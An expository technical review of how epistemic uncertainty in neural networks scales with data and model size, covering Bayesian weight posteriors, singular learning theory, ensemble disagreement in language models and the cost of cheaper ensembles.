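This is clearest in modular addition, where the network completes sums such as 60 + 50 = 13 (mod 97). Each sum has exactly one right answer, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Yet the measured aleatoric uncertainty followed its own scaling law. All of it came from what the network had not learned, so on this task total uncertainty would have been a better measure of the network's ignorance than the epistemic term alone.

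The ImageNet-32 result looks closer to what is expected, since the aleatoric term stayed roughly flat. Rosso and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's noise floor. A true noise floor would keep the term flat, but so would a network too small to become more confident.

### When training choices override the data

Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network toward weights whose neighbors also have low loss, because networks in such flat regions tend to generalize better. When Rosso and colleagues combined it with dropout, epistemic uncertainty rose as the training set grew. They suggest, but did not test, that more data makes the loss surface more sharply curved, which pushes the method toward broad, flat regions containing more varied functions.

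For an exact Bayesian learner with a correct model, more data of the same kind can't increase epistemic uncertainty on average, because the expected predictive entropy can't rise and the noise stays the same. If measured uncertainty rises across whole datasets, that is a sign that the measurement depends on something other than what the data leave unresolved.

The learning-rate schedule also affects measured uncertainty. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and cosine annealing lowers it gradually toward zero. Rosso and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with cosine annealing and with a fixed rate, which ran five times as long. The three uncertainties changed very differently during training under the two schedules. Uncertainty sometimes scaled more clearly with data under a fixed rate, but the researchers could not explain why.

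Training time had a similar effect on modular addition, where clear scaling emerged only after very long training (10,000 passes through the data in the final runs). Rosso and colleagues suspect a link with grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to generalize. Qchohi and Rossi (2026) examined this question in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, tracking uncertainty as a transformer trained on modular arithmetic tasks that it had to infer from a few examples. If the link is real, two researchers who stop training at different points could fit different exponents to the same data.

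The flat result comes from Rosso and colleagues, who fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, to recognize duplicate questions and to answer science questions. They trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and kept the original weights fixed. They then applied the Laplace approximation to the adapters alone. None of the three uncertainties changed with the amount of fine-tuning data. They attribute this to pretraining, which used so much text that the fine-tuning data had little effect. But the method treats billions of pretrained weights as known exactly and considers only values near one solution, so the measured uncertainty could stay flat whether or not the model had much left to learn.

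### Corrupted images

Rosso and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same kinds of photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur at five levels of severity. They had trained the networks only on clean images. Averaged over all corruptions, the uncertainties again followed power laws in the number of training images, and the researchers found the same with Markov chain sampling.

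This makes uncertainty under a shift predictable, but not necessarily accurate. By training on more clean photographs, a network may learn shapes that it can still recognize through blur, or every sampled network may come to make the same mistake about blurred images. Disagreement would fall in both cases, and only checking predictions against the correct labels could tell them apart.

### Is the remaining uncertainty a lack of data?

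Rosso and colleagues argue from their results that "so much data" is typically not enough to make epistemic uncertainty negligible. They are responding to a common doubt about whether anyone needs Bayesian methods when data are plentiful. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues object that the study measured only the part of epistemic uncertainty that shows up as disagreement.

That objection limits what the curves show, but it doesn't undermine the claim. Averaging the members' predictions gives a lower log loss than the average member's, by an amount called the spread, which is close to the mutual information when the predictions are similar. The average member's reducible loss must be at least as large as the spread, because averaging can't bring the loss below the irreducible loss. Persistent disagreement therefore means that single networks still have avoidable error, and any mistakes the members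 share would add to it.

A more serious problem for the claim is that limited data is not the only cause of the disagreement. With dropout, the researcher chooses how many units to switch off, and that number is the same for 12,500 images as for 50,000. Some of the variation reflects how well the network copes with missing units. In deep ensembles, some of the disagreement comes from the random seeds. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compared the disagreement caused by different seeds with the disagreement caused by resampling the training data. On CIFAR-10, a line fitted between the two had a slope of only 0.11, so resampling contributed far less. The study suggests that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. However, seeds probably matter most where the data are consistent with several answers, so more data could still shrink their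 effect.

The claim therefore holds for single networks trained on tens of thousands to about a million images. It is much less certain for models trained on a large share of the web, of which the study tested only Phi-2.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide better evidence on language models. They used their own character-level models because the intermediate checkpoints of public models have different learning rates, so they could not isolate the effect of data there. Beyond about 25 bytes of text per parameter, the spread changed little with more data. At four to five characters per token, 25 bytes is only five or six tokens, compared with 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla.

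If a model's loss keeps falling past that point while the spread stays constant, the extra data must be removing errors that the ensemble members share. Measuring only their disagreement would miss this improvement. In image classifiers, the spread can instead shrink faster than accuracy improves. Deep ensembles showed the fastest fall in epistemic uncertainty, which Rosso and colleagues attribute to shrinking diversity among the members.

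## Why does a Bayesian posterior over network weights not narrow to a point?

In many statistical models, enough data makes the prior irrelevant. According to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior over such a model's parameters approaches a Gaussian centered near the true values as the number of examples N grows. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so its variance falls as 1/N, as in linear regression.

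The theorem holds only if each setting of the parameters gives different predictions and the Fisher information matrix has an inverse. This matrix measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the parameters change slightly. If some combination of parameters can change without affecting any prediction, the matrix has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. No amount of data can determine that combination, so the posterior keeps some of the prior's uncertainty about it.

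Networks break these conditions in several ways. Swapping two hidden units, along with the weights into and out of them, leaves the network's output unchanged. A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights into it and halving the weights out of it also leaves the network's output unchanged. A network with more units than it needs can also divide one unit's contribution to the output among several units. Swaps create separate copies of the same solution, while rescaling and splitting create continuous families of solutions.

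### Two weights and one product

The smallest example is y = a·b·x + noise, a network with one input, one linear hidden unit and two weights. If the noise has variance 1 and x² averages 1, the Fisher matrix has b² and a² on the diagonal and ab off the diagonal. Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0 for every a and b.

Suppose the true product of the weights a and b is 1. After N examples, the posterior standard deviation of ab is about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. But the pairs (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1) all have the same product and fit the data equally well. The posterior therefore concentrates on the hyperbola ab = 1, which has one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

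The prior determines how probability is distributed along the curve ab = 1. If a and b have standard normal priors, the pair (1, 1) is about three times as probable as (2, ½), and more data cannot change that ratio. The positive branch can be written as a = eᵘ and b = e⁻ᵘ. With unlimited data, the density of u is proportional to exp(−cosh 2u), so a has a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.48. Both weights therefore remain uncertain even though the prediction abx becomes certain at every x.

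### Permuted and split neurons

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, works out the posterior for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a Gaussian prior on the weights. He assumes that the true function is such a network and needs M* units.

If the trained network also has M* units, he finds that with unlimited data the posterior becomes a mixture of M*! equally probable points, one for each ordering of the units (120 points for five units). Rescaling adds no further solutions in this account because the Gaussian prior penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is smallest when each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are balanced.

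That argument gives only the most probable weights, not the whole posterior. In the two-weight model, the prior also favors the balanced pair (1, 1), yet the posterior stays spread along the curve. The same should happen to each ReLU unit, so the posterior narrows to points only if the penalty on the weights strengthens as the dataset grows.

If the network has more than M* units, several of them can together replace one true unit. Each copy m in a group of k has the true unit's incoming and outgoing weights multiplied by √cₘ, where the shares cₘ are non-negative and add up to 1. The copy's output is √cₘ · √cₘ = cₘ times the original, so the group's outputs add up to the original. The squared weights also add up to their original total, so the prior gives every split the same density. With two copies and shares of 0.64 and 0.36, for example, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6 times the originals.

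The shares can vary continuously, so the isolated points become surfaces, or manifolds. Near such a surface, the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over fractions that sum to one. Its parameter is (p + 1)/2 for every share, where p is the number of inputs. With five inputs and two copies, each share averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.19, however much data there is. In wider networks, the variance of each unit's weights falls as 1/M, where M is the number of units, but only because the same uncertainty is divided among more units.

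Rügamer tested this on artificial data from a network with five inputs and five hidden units. He sampled the posteriors of networks with 5 to 40 hidden units, using 64 to 16,384 examples. At the correct width of five units, the predictions converged while the total variance of the weights stayed constant. In wider networks, the sampled shares closely followed the Dirichlet distribution. But he started every chain from optimized weights, so the samples may underestimate how far the posterior extends along the rescaling curves.

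### Is leftover weight uncertainty epistemic?

Mutual information and the variance of predictions are both unaffected by changes in the weights that don't change the network's function. Rügamer therefore adds a term for the sum of the weights' posterior variances, which is the trace of their posterior covariance matrix. For a network of the correct width, this sum equals the total squared distance of the units' weight vectors from their average, so it measures how much the units differ from each other.

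If epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty that someone who knew the true process would not have, this remaining uncertainty does not qualify. Such a person would know the probability of every outcome but still not know the order of the hidden units, because that order is arbitrary and does not affect the network's output. The trace of the posterior covariance also depends on the choice of units. Replacing a with a′ = 10a, and the model with y = (a′/10)·b·x, multiplies the variance of that weight by 100 without changing what anyone knows about y.

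Rügamer's best argument for tracking weight uncertainty is practical, since some methods work directly on weights. In continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, a common approach protects the weights that earlier tasks seem to have determined. He found that variance from redundant weights distorted the estimates of importance and restricted updates too much, and that correcting for this variance improved adaptation. This is a good reason to measure weight uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the network has anything left to learn about its task.

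A zero eigenvalue can also reflect uncertainty that matters for predictions. Suppose a model has a second input that is always zero in the training data. The data cannot determine that input's weight, so the Fisher matrix is singular, just as it is for a and b. But the weight affects the prediction whenever the input is nonzero. Uncertainty about the weight is epistemic on any definition, and it causes problems for Bayesian averaging when the inputs shift.

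### How quickly do the predictions settle?

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from about 2001, replaces Bernstein–von Mises for models like these. It describes a model by its learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a version for the neighborhood of one solution. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

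V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

In a regular model, which meets the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the loss is shaped like a bowl around its minimum. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε. With d parameters, its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the exponent λ is d/2. The model y = a·x₁ + b·x₂ has two parameters, a and b, so λ = 1.

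In the model y = a·b·x, the excess loss is ½(ab − 1)², so a pair of weights has excess loss of at most ε if ab is within √(2ε) of 1. These pairs form a strip along the curve ab = 1. Within a bounded region, reducing ε narrows the strip but does not shorten it, so its area is proportional to √ε and λ = ½. Making ε 100 times smaller divides the area by 10, compared with 100 for the regular model.

The learning coefficient determines how fast the expected error falls. Average the probability of the whole dataset over the prior and take minus its logarithm. For large N, the result is approximately N·L + λ log N, where L is close to the lowest achievable loss. One more example therefore adds about

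L + λ[log(N + 1) − log N] ≈ L + λ/N

This increase is the expected loss on the new example for a learner that predicts by averaging over the posterior. If the model can represent the truth, the reducible loss is about λ/N. After 1,000 examples, it is 0.0005 nats for y = a·b·x and 0.001 nats for the regular model. The two weights in y = a·b·x add only as much loss as one weight would, because the data need to determine only their product.

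*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves a general version of this count for polynomial networks at certain special solutions. At these solutions, λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the symmetry group, which for y = a·b·x would be (2 − 1)/2. Other solutions can have even lower values. For example, a loss of w₁²w₂⁴ gives λ = ¼ at its minimum. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) presents an exact algorithm for computing λ in models with two parameters, and uses it to show that λ can even fall as a network gains layers that reuse the same weights.

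### Does λ/N describe real networks?

The theory gives an upper bound on the error from limited data, because λ is at most half the parameter count. For Chinchilla, this bound is 35 billion / 1.4 trillion, or 0.025 nats per token. All three fits of its scaling law give a higher error of at least 0.038 nats, and data exponents less than half the predicted value of 1.

These figures mean that λ/N cannot simply replace the data term in a scaling law. They don't refute the theory, because Chinchilla does not meet its assumptions. The theory assumes averaging over a full posterior and enough data for the limiting formula to apply, whereas Chinchilla's developers trained a single network with one pass through the data. Rosso and colleagues suggest that the theory may help explain their power laws for uncertainty, but they derived a link between generalization error and total uncertainty only for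 linear models.

Part of the gap may come from the posterior shifting between solutions as the dataset grows. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes how the posterior puts more weight on solutions with a lower N × loss + λ log N. Suppose a crude solution has λ = 10 and a loss 0.01 nats above the minimum, while an exact one has λ = 100 and the minimum loss. The crude solution gets more weight until 0.01N exceeds 90 log N, at about 104,000 examples. If a network goes through many such shifts, its loss could fall much more slowly than 1/N over a wide range of dataset sizes.

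Measuring λ in a large network is difficult. Lau and colleagues estimate it by starting from the trained weights, taking gradient steps with added noise while staying close to the starting point, and measuring the average rise in loss. If many nearby weights work equally well, the loss rises little and the estimate is low. For deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions, the estimates closely matched the known values in networks with up to 100 million parameters.

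Nobody knows the true learning coefficient λ for most practical networks. Mathematicians have derived exact values for some shallow networks, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) adds upper bounds for others. For ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues could only compare estimates with each other. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimated λ and raised test accuracy.

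Urdshals and colleagues applied the method to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and got estimates of λ in the hundreds. They list these values among the problems with current practice. A λ of 300, taken literally, would imply an error of a billionth of a nat per token after Pythia's 300 billion training tokens. The sampler is not guaranteed to converge on such networks, and its results depend on a temperature setting, which the researchers had to change from its theoretical value to keep the estimates stable.

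The estimates may still track changes within one model. Urdshals and colleagues rounded each model's weights to a limited number of levels and found the fewest levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this number was almost exactly linear in the estimated λ (R² of at least 0.98). This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because both quantities generally rise during training and the theory predicts a linear relationship with the logarithm of the number of levels rather than the number itself.

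### When every available function is wrong

If no setting of the weights gives the true distribution, the posterior narrows around the settings whose distributions have the lowest KL divergence from the true one. For example, when a straight-line model is fitted to data from a curve, the posterior narrows around the line that best fits the curve.

The posterior's width can also be wrong. Suppose an analyst estimates a mean and assumes that the noise has variance 1 when it is really 4. With a weak prior, the posterior's standard deviation is 1/√N, but the standard deviation of the estimate's actual error is 2/√N. A 95% posterior interval then contains the true mean only 67% of the time, no matter how much data the analyst collects.

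A posterior can even become almost certain of one value when another is equally wrong. For example, if a coin is fair but the model allows only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads, neither value is closer to the truth. Each head raises the log odds of 0.6 over 0.4 by 0.405 and each tail lowers them by the same amount, so the log odds follow a random walk, with a standard deviation of about 40 after 10,000 tosses. At that point, in roughly nine out of ten repetitions, the posterior assigns more than 99% probability to one of the two values, and chance determines which.

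Lau and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that all the best-fitting weights give the same predictions. This is always true when the model can represent the true distribution, but they say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. The theory is also harder to apply to language, because it treats examples as independent draws from one distribution. Urdshals and colleagues treat each chunk of text as one example, which they consider reasonable for pretraining loss but not for a model's capabilities.

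### What samplers and approximations find

A Markov chain that moves in small steps almost never visits more than one ordering of the hidden units, because switching would first require two units to become identical. Even with the No-U-Turn Sampler, which makes larger moves, Rügamer found that the expected number of switches per chain was less than one. This does not harm predictions, since the network computes the same function under every ordering.

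He also compared an ensemble of ten separately trained networks with one that added posterior sampling around each solution. With 64 examples, sampling cut the average test error from 0.281 to 0.220 at the correct width of 5 units, but raised it from 0.258 to 0.299 at 40 units. With 2,048 examples, the two methods' errors were within 0.001 of each other at widths of 10 and above. At 5 units, the plain ensemble had an error of 0.244, compared with 0.203 with sampling, and its results varied widely, probably because some networks had stopped at poor solutions.

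For the two-weight model, the exact posterior can be used to check the approximations that take less compute. The table lists standard deviations on the branch where both weights are positive, after 10,000 examples.

| Method | Weight a | Product ab |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.48 | 0.010 |
| Laplace, sampling the weights | 0.50 | 0.354 |
| Laplace, with a linearized model | 0.50 | 0.010 |
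| Variational, independent weights | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| Ensemble trained with a weight penalty | 0 | 0 |

The Laplace approximation's Gaussian, centered at (1, 1), extends along a straight line, while the real posterior follows a curve. Weights sampled from the Gaussian therefore don't stay on the curve, which creates uncertainty about the product ab that no amount of data removes. Linearizing the model solves this, because the linear version of ab doesn't change along that line.

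The variational approximation treats the weights a and b as independent, so it cannot represent a rise in one that offsets a fall in the other. It shrinks to a small region around one point, which makes both weights look almost certain. Ensemble members trained on the same data all reach the same solution, so they show no disagreement even with ten examples, when the exact posterior for the product ab is still wide.

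Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, argue that in large language models the prior determines the posterior in all but a small subspace of the weights. They therefore treat all weights as equally and independently uncertain, which avoids estimating the posterior covariance. Under this assumption, the epistemic variance of a prediction is proportional to the squared length of its gradient with respect to the weights. On small synthetic problems, the resulting rankings of inputs had correlations between 0.44 and 0.99 with rankings from Markov chain sampling.

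The neglected subspace can matter a great deal because it contains the directions that training data determine. At a = b = 1, the squared gradient of abx is 2x² for any number of training examples N, while the true variance is about x²/N. The squared gradient ranks inputs by uncertainty perfectly in this model, but it does not shrink as more data make the prediction more certain.

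## Do separately trained networks agree more as they get larger?

Separately trained networks usually agree more as they get larger, though in language models the effect is slow. When the parameter count grows tenfold, 63% to 83% of the disagreement between separately trained copies remains. Their reducible loss shrinks faster, so disagreement makes up a larger share of what is left. The first reports of the effect came from small image classifiers, where disagreement appeared to fall much more steeply.

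### The uncertainty hole

A network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways, so one might expect larger networks to disagree more. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested this in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* with ensembles of ten small networks, varying the number of hidden units and the number of training images. They repeated the test with Monte Carlo dropout.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as expected, but it also fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, large networks trained on few images should have been the most uncertain, but their uncertainty was low, which is the "hole" in the paper's title. Accuracy did not drop as the networks grew, so overfitting is an unlikely cause.

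In a separate ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks, uncertainty followed the usual pattern only with about 1,000 training images or more. With fewer images, adding more raised the uncertainty, and the ensemble was about as uncertain on images it classified correctly as on those it got wrong.

Training length may explain part of the hole. Every CIFAR-10 network in the main experiment made 200 passes through its data, so at a fixed batch size, a network trained on 100 images took a hundredth as many steps as one trained on 10,000. Networks whose weights have barely changed since the start of training tend to give every class a similar probability, which makes them agree. Training length doesn't readily explain why wider networks agreed more when trained on the same digits.

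The hole also affected how well the networks detected unfamiliar inputs. Fellaji and Pennerath tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which should have produced higher uncertainty than ordinary test images. Uncertainty separated the two sets worse than random guessing for large networks trained on few images and for small networks trained on many. It separated them well for large networks trained on a lot of data, the combination closest to current practice.

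The expectation that larger networks should disagree more is questionable, because Rügamer's analysis of redundant units shows that extra weights can widen the posterior over weights without adding any new function. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, keep the expectation and attribute the opposite trend to ensembles approximating the posterior badly. When they added a term called a conflictual loss to the training of deep ensembles, uncertainty followed the trends they expected, without worsening accuracy or calibration. If changing the training objective can reverse the trend, the trend reflects how people train ensembles at least as much as what the data leave undetermined.

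### Ensembles inside a network

Kirsch's proposed explanation starts from ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose G is the group a network belongs to and K is its position within the group. The chain rule for mutual information then splits the disagreement about an outcome Y into two parts:

I(Y; G, K) = I(Y; G) + I(Y; K | G)

The first part is disagreement between the groups' averages, and the second is disagreement within the groups. An analysis that treats each group as a single model measures only the first part.

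If four networks forecast rain with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, their mutual information is 0.225 nats. Averaging the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives two pairs that forecast 0.6 and 0.4. The mutual information between the pairs is only 0.020 nats, because the other 0.205 is now disagreement within them. On average across the three possible ways of pairing the networks, about a third of the original mutual information remains. The overall forecast is 50% in every case, so the total uncertainty doesn't change, and the lost epistemic uncertainty is counted as aleatoric.

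When independently trained networks are averaged in groups of k, the variance between the group averages falls as 1/k. Kirsch confirmed this by regrouping 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. He suggested that a large network may work like such a group, averaging the contributions of many internal parts before the final output, which he calls implicit ensembling. This would explain why larger networks disagree less, and perhaps why they often look better calibrated.

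Kirsch also found that disagreement shrank as he widened networks trained on MNIST, and that he could recover some of the lost uncertainty by extracting several sub-models from one large network. He presents implicit ensembling as a hypothesis, and his evidence does not establish it. Regrouping must reduce disagreement for any set of models, wide networks could agree for other reasons, and a procedure that looks for differing sub-models can create disagreement as well as uncover it.

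### What happens at infinite width

Kirsch also argues that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function. Whether they do depends on how the network scales its outputs.

In the standard theory, a layer's output is a sum over its n units divided by √n. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that as n grows, each weight needs to move less and less during training, until a linear approximation around the starting weights describes the network exactly. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) then governs training. It is the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs, and it measures how much a training step on x′ changes the prediction at x. For squared-error loss, a fully trained network computes

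f(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Y + [f₀(x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹f₀(X)]

where X and Y are the training inputs and targets and f₀ is the function the network computed before training. The first term is the same for every member of an ensemble. The bracket depends on the random starting weights. It is zero at the training inputs, where all members fit the targets, but generally not elsewhere.

With one training input x₁, let r be the fraction of a correction at x₁ that carries over to x. The bracket becomes f₀(x) − r·f₀(x₁). If the starting outputs have variance 1 and correlation c, the trained networks' predictions at x have variance

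1 + r² − 2rc

For r = 0.5 and c = 0.8, that is 0.45. The formula does not depend on the width n, so making the networks wider would not remove this disagreement.

The remaining variance is not a Bayesian posterior variance either, since conditioning the same random starting functions on the training point would give 1 − c² = 0.36. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace the mismatch to the earlier layers, which are trained but add no variance to the starting function. They supply the missing variance by adding a fixed random function to each ensemble member. In the infinite-width limit, the modified members are exact samples from a posterior whose prior covariance is Θ, and He and colleagues prove that their ensemble makes more cautious predictions than an ordinary one. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep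 Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) also notes that the distribution the theory gives for an ordinary ensemble's predictions after training is not a posterior.

Mean-field theory, which Lee and colleagues contrast with their own, divides the sum of the hidden units' contributions by the width n instead of √n. If each contribution has a standard deviation of 1, the starting output has a standard deviation of 0.1 at a width of 100 and 0.01 at 10,000, whereas the standard scaling keeps it at 1. In the infinite-width limit, the weights can move far enough to learn new features. For networks with one hidden layer, a deterministic equation describes how the distribution of weights changes during training, so networks that start from the same distribution compute the same function throughout training.

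Kirsch's claim therefore holds under mean-field scaling but not in the standard kernel limit. Real networks have finite width and train with large learning rates and random batches, so we can't infer from either limit how fast disagreement falls in practice.

### Image classifiers at larger sizes

Rosso and colleagues also trained four ResNets, ranging from 11.7 million to 60.2 million parameters, on all of CIFAR-10. Epistemic uncertainty rose with model size when they used IVON, an optimizer that performs variational inference during training, but stayed roughly flat when they used Monte Carlo dropout.

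Rosso and colleagues suggest that larger networks mostly add redundant copies of the same functions. But the networks trained with IVON had the same redundancy, so it can't explain why the results for IVON and dropout differ. They also say that dropout's flat curve probably reflects a limitation of dropout as an inference method.

In vision transformers, epistemic uncertainty under dropout fell as model size increased, at every patch size and depth tested. The decline was slow, with power-law exponents below 0.2, so a tenfold increase in parameters would leave at least 63% of the uncertainty. The proposed explanation is that larger transformers learn smoother representations, which makes the dropout samples more alike.

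None of these size experiments compared separately trained networks. Dropout and IVON each produce variations of the network from a single training run, so the results don't show whether a second run would have reached a different solution.

### Disagreement between language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made that comparison at a much larger scale, using 72 ensembles of public language models and 35 settings of their own character-level models. Pythia, Delphi and DataDecide all include models that differ only in their random seed. For Qwen, they paired models of similar size from two generations, so those models also differ in training data and method. Their largest pair is two versions of DeepSeek-V3, which have 671 billion parameters each but shared their early training.

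They used geometric pooling, which averages the models' log probabilities, converts the averages back to probabilities, and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose two models give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The geometric pool gives 0.75, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary average. If it rains, the models' average loss is 0.399 nats and the pool's loss is 0.288. If it stays dry, the losses are 1.498 and 1.386. The spread is the difference between the two losses, which is 0.112 nats in both cases. With geometric pooling, the spread on a given input depends only on the predictions, not on the outcome.

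Small ensembles understate the disagreement among all possible training runs, so the measured spread was multiplied by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of members. The corrected spread fell roughly as N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters. The table compares γ with the exponent for the reducible loss of single models on web text from August 2026.

| Family | Parameters in spread fit | Members | Spread exponent γ | Reducible-loss exponent | Spread left after 10 times the parameters | Reducible loss left |
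|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 405M | 6 to 10 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 73% | 64% |
| DataDecide, C4 data | 76M to 1.3B | 3 | 0.162 | 0.253 | 69% | 56% |
| DataDecide, Dolma data | 191M to 1.3B | 3 | 0.152 | 0.246 | 70% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.5B to 15B | 2 | 0.118 | 0.222 and 0.247 | 76% | 60% and 57% |
| Delphi | 0.4B to 9.7B | 3 | 0.200 | 0.313 | 63% | 49% |
| Character-level | 0.9M to 170M | 2 to 3 | 0.082 | 0.164 | 83% | 69% |

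The slow decline is more certain than any single exponent. For Pythia, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded runs whose loss was unusually high for their size. In a check that averaged over pairs of runs, including those runs raised γ from 0.138 to 0.169. Leaving out the two smallest Pythia sizes raised it to 0.200. They also left the two smallest DataDecide sizes out of the fit. Those two sizes had almost identical spreads, so the decline may begin only above a certain model size. The choice of measure matters less, since ordinary pooling and mutual information gave similar exponents.

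The character-level models can be compared only roughly with the width limits, because the larger models also trained on more data. Depth in these models grows in proportion to width, so the parameter count N grows as the cube of the width. If disagreement were inversely proportional to width, as mean-field scaling suggests, it would fall as N^−0.33. In the standard kernel limit, it would level off. On text like the training data, disagreement fell as N^−0.12, which is between the two predictions.

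### Visible and invisible error

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the spread the visible part of the average member's reducible loss, because it shows up as disagreement between members. The invisible part is the reducible loss of the pooled ensemble, which consists of errors the members share. Some of these errors come from the architecture's limited capacity, and others from common training data or imperfect optimization.

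In Delphi, the spread fell by 48%, from 0.031 nats per byte at 447 million parameters to 0.016 at 9.7 billion. Using Delphi's best estimate of the loss floor, the average member's reducible loss fell by 63%, from 0.348 to 0.129. The visible share rose from 8.9% to 12.6% even though the members agreed more, because the errors they shared shrank proportionally faster than the differences between them.

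This rise depends on the floor, because a higher floor leaves less reducible loss, which makes the same spread a larger share of it. The measured losses and spreads for Delphi give the visible shares below.

| Assumed floor (nats per byte) | Visible share at 447M | Visible share at 9.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The last three rows cover the range of floors that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider plausible. The trend reverses for all the public families if the floor is zero. The break-even floor is between 0.144 and 0.204, depending on the family, so the conclusion holds unless the floor estimates are at least a fifth too high. An error that large is possible, given how much such estimates vary with the fitted formula.

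They also measured the visible share without a floor, using a stronger model's predictions in place of the true probabilities. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, was the reference for the Qwen pairs. The visible share again rose overall with size in every family. But if larger models share more of the reference's mistakes, their measured error will be too low and their visible share too high, which could by itself make the share appear to rise with size.

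The two scaling laws in the table can't both hold forever. The spread can never exceed the average member's reducible loss, but a slower power law eventually overtakes a faster one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore also fitted separate power laws to the visible and invisible parts, which keeps the share below 100%. Both descriptions fit the existing models about equally well. Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, the separate laws give visible shares from 13% for the character-level models to 33% for Qwen. On those projections, most of a very large model's learnable error would still be shared by every member. (The same laws predict when several models should beat one larger model on the same budget, which is a separate question.)

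### Where disagreement persists

Disagreement falls slowly as networks get larger, partly because it is concentrated on difficult tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens into six groups by how uncertain a fixed reference model was about them, then measured disagreement on each group across Pythia model sizes. Disagreement fell quickly on the easy tokens and slowly on the hard ones, so the hard tokens accounted for a growing share of the total. No one has yet explained why total disagreement follows a power law.

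A longer context reduces the spread at first but has little effect after that. On passages from books, the spread dropped substantially over roughly the first 16 tokens. For three Qwen pairs, each further doubling of the context lowered it by only 0.001 to 0.002 nats per token, so ten doublings, from 32 tokens to 32,768, would lower it by less than 0.02. In the largest DataDecide models trained on C4, a longer context slightly increased the spread.

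The kind of text makes a bigger difference. On chess games, folk tunes in text notation, molecular formulas and computer-checked mathematics, the spread could be several times higher than on web text. It still fell roughly as a power law in model size, but with different exponents. The training data may well have included these subjects, so the result applies to specialized text, but not necessarily to kinds of text the models had never seen.

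Disagreement between separately trained networks shrinks as they get larger, but it becomes more useful for finding the contexts where a model is most wrong. At the largest size tested in each public family, a straight-line fit on disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation between contexts in estimated reducible loss, while a single model's predictive entropy explained 10% to 27%. In the character-level models, entropy predicted this loss better than disagreement did at every size.

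### Cheaper ensembles lose most of the disagreement

Training several large language models from scratch is expensive, so researchers look for ways to share the work. In late branching, one run continues as several copies, each of which sees the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their character-level models by splitting runs after 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of training. Compared with independent runs, the share of the spread that was lost followed

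share lost ≈ 0.857 (b/T)^0.445

where b is the amount of training before the split and T is the total. For an ensemble of two, sharing half of the training saves a quarter of the compute.

| Split after | Compute saved for a pair | Predicted loss of spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of training | 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 90% (extrapolated) | 45% | 82% |

This is a poor way to save computation when the disagreement is needed, because the disagreement falls much faster than the computation does. The law can't hold all the way to the end of training, where it predicts that 86% of the disagreement is lost. The copies are identical at that point, so all of it is lost. The law is also based on only one original run and one independent run at each size.

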